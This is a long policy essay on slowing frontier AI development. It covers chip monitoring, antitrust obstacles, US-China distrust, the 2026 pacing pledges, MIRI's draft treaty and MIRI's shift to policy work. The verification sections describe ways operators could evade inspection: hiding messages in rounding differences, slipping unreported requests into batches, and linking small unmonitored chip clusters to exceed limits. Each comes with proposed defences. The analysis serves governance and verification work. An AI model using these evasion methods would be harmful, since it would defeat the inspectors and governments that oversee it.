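An agreement achieves little if a developer who has not signed it can quickly catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

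Scher and colleagues at MIRI would offer countries outside an agreement reasons to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure. They would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out, and use sanctions if necessary. Within one country, the remedy is a law that covers everyone.

Hardware is easier to verify than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, power use and tips from employees. Training also requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore limit chips to slow connections, which would let a company serve its customers but not easily train a new model.

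Scher and colleagues think that owners of AI chips could probably get around the remote monitoring available now, so inspectors would need to be on site, or the chips would have to stay switched off until the technology improves. Researchers could help by designing chips that reliably report how they are used without revealing a customer's data or a state's secrets. Without this kind of technical governance research, a treaty would need far more intrusive inspections.

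Chip records would not show whether a company tests its models properly. An evaluator working inside the company could find out, if the company shares enough information and the evaluator is free to report bad news.

### Competition law

Rivals that agree to slow down look like a cartel, which restricts what its members sell in order to raise prices. Competition law exists partly to stop this. Askell and colleagues note that firms in a price war also face a collective-action problem, but customers benefit when the firms fail to solve it. If firms fail to cooperate in a race that endangers the public, the result is bad for everyone.

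American law does not clearly separate the two cases. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents of a pacing agreement could describe it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection. Companies would also have to consider trade secrets, export controls, duties to shareholders and private lawsuits.

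Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of legal action can deter companies from working together. He lists several ways they could cooperate, including testing each other's models, telling each other about accidents, sharing computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause. These probably carry very different legal risks. A company that tells a rival about an accident can still sell whatever it likes, whereas an agreed pause directly limits what customers can buy.

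Six companies already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead says few details of how the agreement works are public. He wants Congress or regulators to specify which kinds of cooperation are lawful, drawing on existing rules for joint research. Anthropic asked American regulators for such guidance in 2024. Congress could instead order all developers to slow down. Companies that merely obeyed the order would not be making an agreement with each other, so most of the legal problem would disappear.

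An exemption from antitrust law would need limits, because companies allowed to meet to discuss how fast to develop models could also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. Discussions like these would be harder to have if an official attended the meetings and published what the companies decided.

### Distrust between the United States and China

States have more to fear than companies do from holding back while rivals press ahead, because a company may lose customers but a government may expect to lose a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, which then arms in response. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world, which makes the gain from cheating on an agreement look enormous.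 Governments also find it harder to judge the power of an opponent's AI than to count its missiles.

Some of the five factors may favor caution more than they first appear to. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with neither government in control of what it had built, so *d* may be much lower than officials assume. Other analysts they cite expect spies to make any lead short-lived, which would reduce *c*. Rendall and colleagues also do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If these views are right, the United States has less to lose by being careful than it supposes, and by racing it could provoke China to race too.

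However, these points help only if leaders believe them, and a foreign government can only infer China's intentions. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which excludes the possibility that both sides lose the race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan made this criticism easier because it would have democracies coordinate first and approach authoritarian governments later.

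Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety on its own as well as through cooperation. A government can require its own companies to test their models without having to trust its rivals, and doing so gives them some evidence of its intentions. Agreements can also begin with steps that carry little risk if the other side cheats, such as exchanging information about accidents, and add limits once inspections have built some trust.

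### Who gains from a slowdown

Companies behind the leaders may suspect that a common rule will keep them behind. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel in which only rich, established companies could afford to follow the rules. The worry is reasonable where compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million.

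A rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power would spare most small companies the cost of complying, but not a newcomer that wants to train a leading model. A limit on the pace of progress would also tend to preserve the current ranking of the leaders. This is partly unavoidable if the limit works, because the chance to overtake a rival drives the race.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, though it does not make the argument for slowing down wrong.

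The same concern applies to the people who check compliance. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, and each breach it overlooks reduces *q*, though none of this shows that either organisation has been lenient. A regulator could avoid the conflict by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

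### The attempts of 2026

The first attempt came in July, when employees of the leading companies used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder points out that they wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also disagreed about the tools. One signatory from Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

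The letter was not binding, but it may have increased trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Each company could now see that senior people at its rivals shared the concern. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, among the signatories' employers, OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment.

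*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a slowdown in three steps. According to Outlook India's summary, companies would first give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with governments involved where necessary. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would be much harder.

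Anthropic adopted the first step alone, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that much access could check safety practices, report incidents and examine a model during training, when outsiders normally see nothing. This improves detection, but the pledges set no limit on speed for the evaluators to enforce, and a company that receives a bad report faces only embarrassment.

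Amodei had proposed a stronger remedy earlier in the year. According to The Decoder, he wanted the law to require outside experts to test models and to let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous ones, much as American regulators inspect aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily to follow them.

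The White House Accord of 29 September covers more companies than the evaluator pledges, but it too is voluntary and doesn't limit the pace of development. A few days earlier, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, Axios reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and the talks may reveal which terms each would accept, but neither places any limit on developers.

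The European Union's AI Act makes some safety measures legally binding. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer such models in Europe, and Felstead sees it as a way to raise the minimum standard for all providers at once.

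| | Whom it binds | What it limits | How others learn of a breach | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Nothing | No provision | No provision |
| Evaluator pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Nothing | Evaluators inside the company | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Requires internal controls, but sets no speed limit | Outside assessor | No legal penalty |
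| US–China dialogue | No developer | Nothing | A channel for incidents | No provision |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models in the EU market | Requires testing and risk reduction, but sets no speed limit | Company reports and official investigation | Fines |

Only the Act has an entry in every column, and it caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If officials detected one breach in four, the expected fine would be at most $375 million, which might not deter a company that expected to gain a decisive lead. The Act also doesn't require companies to slow down, so they could respond to safer models by racing harder, as the labs in Gan's model do.

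### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published the most demanding design in November 2025. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a strong record of solving alignment problems and governments could control other risks such as misuse. The United States and China would lead, and as many other countries as possible would join.

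The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance and accept monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new run of that size would be illegal. People could still use existing models and develop narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or driving.

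Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the training limits. By the draft's figures for the chip, 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24.

Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a model that would originally have taken 16 H100s two years to train would take them three days. The draft therefore also bans or monitors research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies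 employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. To partly compensate, both countries could use their own intelligence services and would receive all the data the treaty's technical body collects.

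A country that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, other members could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or attack its data centres. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and the remaining members could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

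### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to sign an agreement, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. They also propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures and adding stricter terms later. This makes it easier to begin, but governments that may not share MIRI's view of the risk would still have to consent to each later stage.

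Enforcement against the two leading members, the United States and China, is the weakest part of the design. An attack on a small state's data centre might stop its project, but an attack on an American or Chinese one could start a nuclear war, so each government may doubt the other's threat. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which the two countries install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large groups of AI chips. These switches would make the penalty more credible, but an opponent could also use them to attack, so each government would need great confidence that nobody could misuse them.

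The draft treaty would also concentrate power. Governments would monitor researchers and control the most important computers, and the United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of its other members. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and they propose limiting them to a narrow purpose, sharing control among several countries and requiring openness. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely without a treaty, because anyone who doubts this would see the treaty as a certain loss of freedom in exchange for protection from an unlikely danger.

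The harm from delay is easiest to see in medicine. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. If he is right, during a halt of several decades many people would die of diseases that AI could have cured. The exemption for medical AI would save some of them, but nobody knows how much medical progress depends on the general systems that the draft forbids. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could end it early if they came to believe that was safe.

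If governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI, and they rely on monitoring to give enough warning of cheating.

The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was not obvious that existing models could do much to create superintelligence just by running. That choice has become harder to defend. Eleven months later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If existing models can do that research, inspectors will also have to check what people use them for. Scher and colleagues expect those checks to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible.

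## How organisations have revised the division of work

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It had changed direction several times before, usually because it had revised its view of what was most likely to prevent a disaster. It now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

### From building AI faster to halting it

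Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says that Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and that the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities of people who cared about preventing human extinction and about reasoning well. In 2013 it moved to mathematics, where it thought it had an advantage, and tried to help the new field of alignment start well outside MIRI. In 2017 it began more engineering-heavy research, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent.

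In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Outsiders could not easily check this judgement because MIRI had kept most of the results private. MIRI scaled back its alignment research and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views.

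### Why MIRI turned to policy

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some people at MIRI had expected, which suggested to them that dangerous AI might need few or no further ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, though one researcher forecast 52 years.

The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In December 2023 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum on AI. The American senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking those present how likely they thought a doomsday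 scenario was, according to Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter. In a written statement, Bourgon said he still hoped that alignment was solvable in principle, but that it might take several generations of research.

MIRI became less hopeful about a timely technical solution and more hopeful about government action, but it still called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of solving alignment in time fell from 10 to 2 per cent and the chance of an effective agreement rose from 1 to 4 per cent, pursuing an agreement would become the better option, even though it would probably fail.

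This reverses the ranking Soares gave in June 2015, when he found the technical path slightly more promising. It is consistent with his statement in July 2015 that a good outcome needs both a correct design and coordination, because somebody still has to do the research that would make it safe to end a halt. In 2015 MIRI could work on the design and leave coordination to others. By 2024 it thought researchers would run out of time unless governments acted first.

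Soares and Yudkowsky go further than most advocates of a pause. They think people should first find ways to increase human intelligence, then leave alignment to those who are smarter. This could require a very long halt. One commenter on the announcement estimated that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to generations, while others thought gene editing could work much sooner.

There was little evidence that the public had become receptive. An article's popularity shows interest, but it doesn't show that people will support a treaty. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), marketing specialists at the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, found that the public worries less about extinction from AI than about job losses and damage to human relationships. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. MIRI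 had more reason for hope by that autumn, when AI developers' employees and chief executives were calling for a slowdown, but no government had agreed to a halt.

If governments will not stop AI development now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide they must. This fallback needs less political support than stopping now.

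### Objections and replies

In a footnote to the announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted that communication and policy work could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had a greater advantage over other organisations in research. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments and to concentrate on technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She did not expect much regulation within one to three years, so she thought persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies with technical evidence would achieve more than appealing to the public with philosophical arguments.

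MIRI followed part of this advice. Within months it was setting up a team for technical work on regulation, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members. The public campaign went ahead as well.

Another objection was that MIRI had given up on alignment too early. The commenter who counted only ten to twenty people with original approaches added that many of them started from similar assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest, until Einstein dropped the assumption and made rapid progress. A field can look stuck because its researchers share a mistaken assumption, so the commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches. The comparison shows that a sudden breakthrough is possible, but not how likely one is within ten years, which a person deciding what to work on needs to know.

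A third group worried about MIRI's credibility. If it spent several years telling the public that alignment is extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress was not real. One critic recalled arguing with MIRI in 2011, when it seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and thought it was now overconfident that alignment was hard. A mistake in a large public campaign could also discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. This critic put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half and thought that was more than enough to justify a pause, so the case for a pause does not depend on MIRI's greater pessimism.

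A MIRI staff member replied that the institute should say what it believes and that, if it is wrong, people should trust it less and trust the organisations that were right more. MIRI also did not intend to base its whole case on the claim that alignment will take generations. Policymakers can more easily check than that claim that the problem is unsolved, that experts do not agree on a solution, and that many leaders of the field see a serious chance of failure. Relying on these points reduces the risk to MIRI's credibility, but audiences may still remember the strongest version of a warning.

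Some readers found the announcement demoralising and feared it would drive young researchers away from alignment. Another reader answered that people should do what they think will work, rather than pursue a plan they have lost faith in just to keep up other people's morale.

### What MIRI has done since

MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for a campaign. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it projected spending of $5.6 million for 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. The change of direction therefore did not make MIRI much larger, but mainly changed what its money bought. MIRI (2025) told supporters that donations had once led to alignment papers, and more recently to the governance team's work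 and a book with its launch campaign.

The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was available in seven other languages by June 2026. That month MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for these subjects will be more willing to consider its warnings about extinction. This is a sensible response to findings like the Seismic Foundation's. In the same quarter MIRI asked the American government to lead a global halt, in an article in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Its staff also spoke at debates, on television and at a meeting of chief executives. MIRI said it had received generous donations, so the doubts about funding had eased.

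These records of activity do not show whether the campaign changed any government's policy, and MIRI's influence would be hard to separate from that of the AI incidents and the developers' own warnings in 2026.

### Technical governance research

Thiergart's proposal to use technical skill for regulation belongs to technical governance research. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* also includes evaluations, safeguards and access controls in the field. The workshop was part of a leading machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six papers that its team contributed.

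The team's research agenda, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and favours building an off switch and then halting. A halt would be easiest to check if all the chips were off, since a large data centre in use needs a great deal of power and cooling. But then nobody could use the chips for anything, as *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out. If governments want to keep harmless uses of AI, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing.

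The paper that won the workshop's best-paper award addresses one part of this problem. An operator tells an inspector which model its chips ran, on which requests, and what answers the model produced. The inspector does not trust the operator, so she picks some of the requests, runs the same model on them and compares her results with the reported answers.

The results usually differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

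AI chips also handle several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, which can slightly change the results. An inspector who doesn't know the batch size has to accept an approximate match. A dishonest operator could then hide messages in the small differences, or slip extra requests into a batch without reporting them.

The remedy that Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, proposes is to record more about each computation:

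1. The operator records the type of chip, the versions of the software, the form of the model and the way the work is divided among chips. These seldom change.
2. For each pass through the model, the operator also records the batch size, which is a single whole number.
3. The inspector reproduces these conditions and runs the chosen requests again.
4. If any bit of the result differs, the operator's claim fails.

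When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs gave identical results, even on chips of the same type at different cloud companies. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived. Switching software solved this for the model Cankaya examined closely. Another approach is to force the chips to add in the same order at every batch size. One earlier version of this approach reduced the chips' output by about 20 per cent, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports a very small loss with its own version.

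An inspector may not own the same chips as a rival state, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It exactly predicted results from four types of Nvidia chip. The test of a complete pass used a small model with 36 layers, so someone would still have to extend the method to the largest systems.

Inspectors can also miss an extra request even when the results match exactly. Some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Inspectors also cannot rerun a computation that the operator never declared. To address this, another of the six papers proposes tapping every cable into and out of a data centre and storing a fingerprint of the traffic elsewhere. Inspectors could not read the data, but they could require the owner to send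 it again and check that the fingerprints match. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines the taps with recomputation in a system that existing data centres could install quickly.

Such checks could also make safety research more effective. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* suggests that verification might prevent risk compensation, because each developer could be sure that the others were not offsetting safety improvements by building more powerful systems.

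The team has also found problems with a proposal from its own side, MIRI's draft treaty, which depends on monitoring large groups of chips. In one of the six papers, Robi Rahman estimates that developers could pass 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit on training, by linking many groups of chips that are each too small to monitor. The hardware would cost less than $4 billion, which is unattractive but not prohibitive for a state or a large company. Rahman recommends adding chip tracking and whistleblower protections. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that developers who are catching up might need 60 times less computation each year because of better algorithms, whereas the draft cites a factor of about three. At the higher rate, a model that takes two years to train on the largest unmonitored group of chips would take about 12 days a year later.

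This work has the weakness that Soares saw in alignment research. A correct inspection method is useless if no government signs an agreement that uses it. The method may still help bring about an agreement, since a government that believes cheating is undetectable has a good reason not to sign one.

### How many people do each kind of work

The most detailed recent estimate of the field's size, from September 2025, is the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same person earlier estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. By these estimates, the technical share fell from three quarters to a little over half.

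Part of that change probably comes from better counting. The non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022 had 294 people in the 2025 count, and nearly two thirds of them are unlikely to have joined in three years. But some of the growth is certainly real, because organisations founded since 2022 account for another 195 people, 85 of them at new government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

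The person who made the count found organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. This misses people who work on safety in universities and companies that do not describe themselves as safety organisations, and readers pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent. An academic at one Berkeley centre counted 18 technical staff there, while the list had 10. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on the relevant risks. The technical table also lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. The totals are accurate enough to show that the two fields are now similar in size, but not which is larger.

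Safety staff are hardest to count at large companies. The list gives a total of 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and leaves out Anthropic's policy staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) uses public information to estimate safety teams as a share of all employees at five large AI companies. The estimates were all below 5 per cent, and the lowest was below 1 per cent.

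Headcounts are also a poor guide to spending, since a safety researcher at a large company may earn far more than a campaigner and need expensive computers. Leaders of safety organisations who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that the field lacked able people more than money. When 58 of them chose up to three areas that most needed more resources, advocacy and policy were among the most popular and technical research came tenth out of 14. The organisers had invited people with similar views and given them essays to read beforehand, so the results are evidence about only one part of the field. They do suggest that MIRI is not the only organisation changing its priorities. The Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's research money in 2015, appears in the 2025 count as an advocacy organisation.

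### Research and advocacy within governance

People who move from technical research to governance do not necessarily end up talking to politicians. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group counted about 203 people doing research on AI governance in the United States and 56 doing advocacy, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He classified people by job title, using their organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers and his staff of ten. Including his staff would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1 to one.

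He argued that research on governance mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but two friends building a house should not spend half their labour on surveying. The argument can be written as a formula. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction *k*. The total effect is

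*A*(1 + *kR*).

One more advocate adds 1 + *kR* and one more researcher adds *kA*, so the advocate adds more unless *A* is greater than *R* + 1/*k*. If *k* is 2 per cent, for example, another researcher adds more only when advocates outnumber researchers by more than 50. With 56 advocates and 203 researchers, one more advocate adds about 5.1 and one more researcher about 1.1.

The conclusion that advocates should outnumber researchers holds for any positive *k*, but it assumes that research has no effect except through advocates. The formula leaves out officials who read a paper themselves and researchers who later join a government. It also leaves out a new inspection method that makes an agreement possible, which no amount of advocacy could replace. The argument is strongest against general studies that comment on no particular law, which were his main target. He also had a stake, since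 most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his group.

### Where one more person should work

The first few people in a neglected field can take the most promising problems, and later arrivals usually add less. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that one more person's contribution is proportional to

*wst*/*N*,

where *w* is the importance of the field, *s* is how good the person is at the work, *t* is the chance that the work is finished in time to matter, and *N* is the number of people already there.

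Suppose a mathematician is twice as good at technical research as at governance, and the two fields are equally important and equally likely to deliver in time. With the 2022 figures, she should have chosen governance, since 1/100 is more than 2/300. With the 2025 figures, she should choose technical research, since 2/600 is more than 1/500. If the counts are roughly right, neglect used to be a strong reason to move people between the two broad fields, but skill now matters more.

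Smaller fields still vary widely in size. After MIRI wound down its work on agent foundations, the kind of mathematics it had taken up in 2013, only eight people were working in that area, at three organisations, according to the 2025 count. The nine organisations that the count classes as advocacy groups have 79. But a field can be small because most people who looked at it thought it unpromising, in which case *w* is low as well as *N*. The count does not show whether the eight researchers are pursuing a neglected but promising approach or one that has failed.

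The time each project needs can change the answer again. If the mathematician's project needs eight years and has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time, while a policy project needs three and has an 80 per cent chance, her contributions become 1/600 and 0.8/500, which are almost equal. MIRI thinks most technical alignment work is so unlikely to finish in time that even great skill would not make up for it. People who expect more time, or faster progress, can reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. Retraining also takes time, so when time is short a technical person may do better in technical governance research, which uses skills she already has.

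AI systems now do part of the technical research, which affects both *s* and *N*. A researcher who directs them well may produce much more than before. But as the systems need less direction, they become more like additional researchers, and one more human adds less. Arb Research reports that the leaders of one of the five large companies expected to automate AI research fully by mid-2027. If that is even roughly right, people should leave the work that machines will soon do cheaply and concentrate on problems that they cannot safely delegate, including how to check the machines' results. Leaders in the field disagree about how far research can be automated. Some regard automated alignment research as a workable strategy, and others ask how it differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

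Governments cannot delegate their consent to an agreement in the same way, and they may have less time to give it. Barnett argues in another of the six papers that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release models that can automate AI research. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing verification now. Someone who expects AI to solve most of the technical problem still has a reason to work on coordination first, because the systems that speed up safety research may also make an agreement harder to enforce.
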